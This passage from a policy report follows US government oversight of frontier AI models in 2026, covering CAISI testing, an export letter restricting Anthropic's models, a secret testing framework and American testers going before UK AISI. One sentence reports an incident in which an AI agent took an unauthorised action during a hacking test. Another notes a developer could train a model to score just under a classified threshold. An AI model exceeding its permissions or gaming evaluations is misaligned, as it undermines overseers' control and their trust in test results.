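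An export restriction is a crude way to make a model safer, however, because it controls who may use the model but does not find or fix its weaknesses. Since this one was based on citizenship, it would have allowed an American criminal to use Mythos 5 but not a foreign hospital that wanted to search its own systems for flaws. The letter also did not replace CAISI's work, because officials still needed tests to know which models to worry about. CAISI has published no assessment of Mythos 5 or Fable 5, so outsiders cannot tell whether its results led to the letter.

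CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls. A developer that voluntarily gives CAISI a dangerous model is therefore informing the department that can restrict the model's sale. That could make companies more careful about what they share. It could also make them more willing to cooperate, because a company whose model the government has already tested is less likely to be surprised by a letter from the department after launch.

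Customers also had alternatives. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the letter, for as little as a quarter of the price of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that restrictions on American models made open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 more attractive. GLM-5.2 was not as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, let alone Mythos 5, but a foreign developer who wanted a dependable coding tool might have preferred it because no government could switch it off.

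The Kimi K3 report gives some idea of how long restrictions on one company can delay the spread of a capability. By July, four closed models on public sale had completed UK AISI's simulated corporate attack, The Last Ones, which only Mythos Preview could finish in early April. Kimi K3 had also completed it once, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July. Anthropic's Jack Clark had expected Chinese open-weight models to take more than a year to reach Mythos Preview's level. That looks too long for attacks on weakly defended networks, but his forecast held up better for building exploits, where Kimi K3 was still far behind.

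OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without needing a letter. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had warned about this kind of informal pressure when Trump signed the order. A company can refuse a request, but it has less reason to when the government can restrict its products by other means.

### Another change of director

Chris Fall left CAISI in July, three months after taking over. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure without explaining it, and Axios's sources said he had resigned. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director of CAISI. Raman was the third person to lead it since April, after Collin Burns, who lasted four days, and Fall.

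Fall left a few weeks after officials stopped CAISI from publishing, but there is no public evidence that the two events were connected. CAISI's agreements did not depend on him, and Raman had already been overseeing the unit as head of NIST, its parent agency. The practical effect was probably that CAISI lost a full-time leader while other departments were setting up their own tests, since Raman also had the rest of NIST to run.

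Johnson adds that the White House had by then made CAISI's work one of its main ways of judging which models were a real advance in hacking or other abilities. The June order gave the formal decision about hacking ability to the NSA's director, but CAISI had the tests and the staff, so officials could still rely on its results while keeping them out of public view.

CAISI was not growing to meet the demand. The administration had asked Congress for 34 more positions in the fiscal year that began on 1 October. On 30 September, none of the six teams that NIST listed at CAISI was hiring. They included the teams for hacking, chemistry and biology, and the assessment of frontier models.

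### The secret framework and the trusted partners

In August, the White House finished the voluntary framework required by the June order and kept it secret. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were still refusing to disclose anything about it.

There is a reasonable case for keeping part of the framework secret. The order classified the hacking tests, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. But it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how a developer applies, how long officials usually keep a model, or what happens after a bad result. Unless these ordinary rules of procedure are published, the public cannot tell whether the government treats a company it dislikes the same way as one it favours. That is a serious gap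 when one of the companies is Anthropic, which the government had spent months fighting in court.

The choice of trusted partners matters just as much, because a bank left out may face an attack from a powerful model before it can prepare. Anthropic chose its Project Glasswing partners itself and named the main ones. The framework gave officials a formal part in such decisions, but because it is secret, outsiders cannot see the criteria for choosing partners or check whether small utilities and rural hospitals have a fair chance of being chosen.

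Google launched Gemini 4 Argon much as Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview. On 30 September it gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Google calls its trusted-access scheme the Fairwind Program. If Google took part in the government's framework and officials used the full 30 days, they could have had the model from 31 August.

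Two days before Google's launch, President Trump gathered AI industry leaders to sign a joint safety agreement, according to *Google unveils a new AI model but is in no hurry to release it* (Ginzburg, 2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet. He had called off an earlier signing ceremony in May. The new agreement does not seem to have replaced CAISI's partnerships, which NIST still described as current on the day of Google's launch.

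In October Lawfare published an analysis titled *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The government had said it was not requiring licenses, but then forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit another. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein had expected private arrangements instead of a formal system, but officials now had both.

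"Licensing" fairly describes the pressure on companies but overstates the law. No published rule required a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and a developer could still decline to take part in the framework. In some ways companies would have been better off under a real licensing law, which would normally set out what an applicant must prove and how to appeal against a refusal. Anthropic instead received a letter after its models were already on sale.

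### American testers before British ones

In September the US government asked that its own testers see new models before UK AISI did. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The institute could do little about this. It has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, but describe its early access as under threat. CAISI also lacks this legal power, but American companies have much more to fear from their own government than from Britain's, as Anthropic had learned in June.

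Officials could defend the request on security grounds, because each organisation that holds an unreleased model is another target for spies. UK AISI's own disclosures, which are to its credit, show that the risk is real. On 1 October it acknowledged that it had recently changed the security of its evaluations and still had work to do. It has also published an incident report about an AI agent that did something unauthorised during a hacking test.

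A request to go first could have much the same effect in practice as a ban, though it is milder on paper. If American testers used all 30 days allowed by the order, the British could not start until the developer was ready to release the model to its partners. They could still test models after release, but by then it would be too late to delay the launch or strengthen the safeguards before it.

The public would lose more than the British government would. UK AISI's tests were the best independent evidence about Mythos Preview in April, and the institute published the results within days of Anthropic's announcement. CAISI, which presumably saw some of the same models, published nothing comparable. If American testers go first and keep their results secret, while British testers come later or not at all, people outside government will know less about the next such model when it appears.

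The two institutes had worked together on Kimi K3 as recently as July. They had no need to compete over a Chinese model that would soon be free to download. With unreleased American models, the US government could decide that being first mattered more than also having an ally's assessment.

### CAISI at the end of the year

CAISI also changed its name, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term that usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. In early December he said, "It's not artificial, it's super" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

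The center's duties barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as it stood in late November, repeats Lutnick's 2025 instructions almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The duties it lists include leading unclassified evaluations, but not the classified testing that the May agreements were meant to support. NIST may have reused the old text, or the NSA may now lead the classified testing.

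CAISI is still publishing guidance on how to test. One draft, open for public comment until 22 February 2027, covers ways to measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains by using a model. Another covers how to prepare for incidents that occur during a model's training or evaluation. This kind of guidance is useful to every developer and reveals nothing about a particular company's product, so it is less likely to provoke another instruction to stop publishing.

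NIST has not announced that any of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have changed or ended. That is only modest reassurance, because NIST's list of CAISI's work does not include the agreements. If one of the companies had quietly stopped taking part, NIST's public pages would probably look the same.
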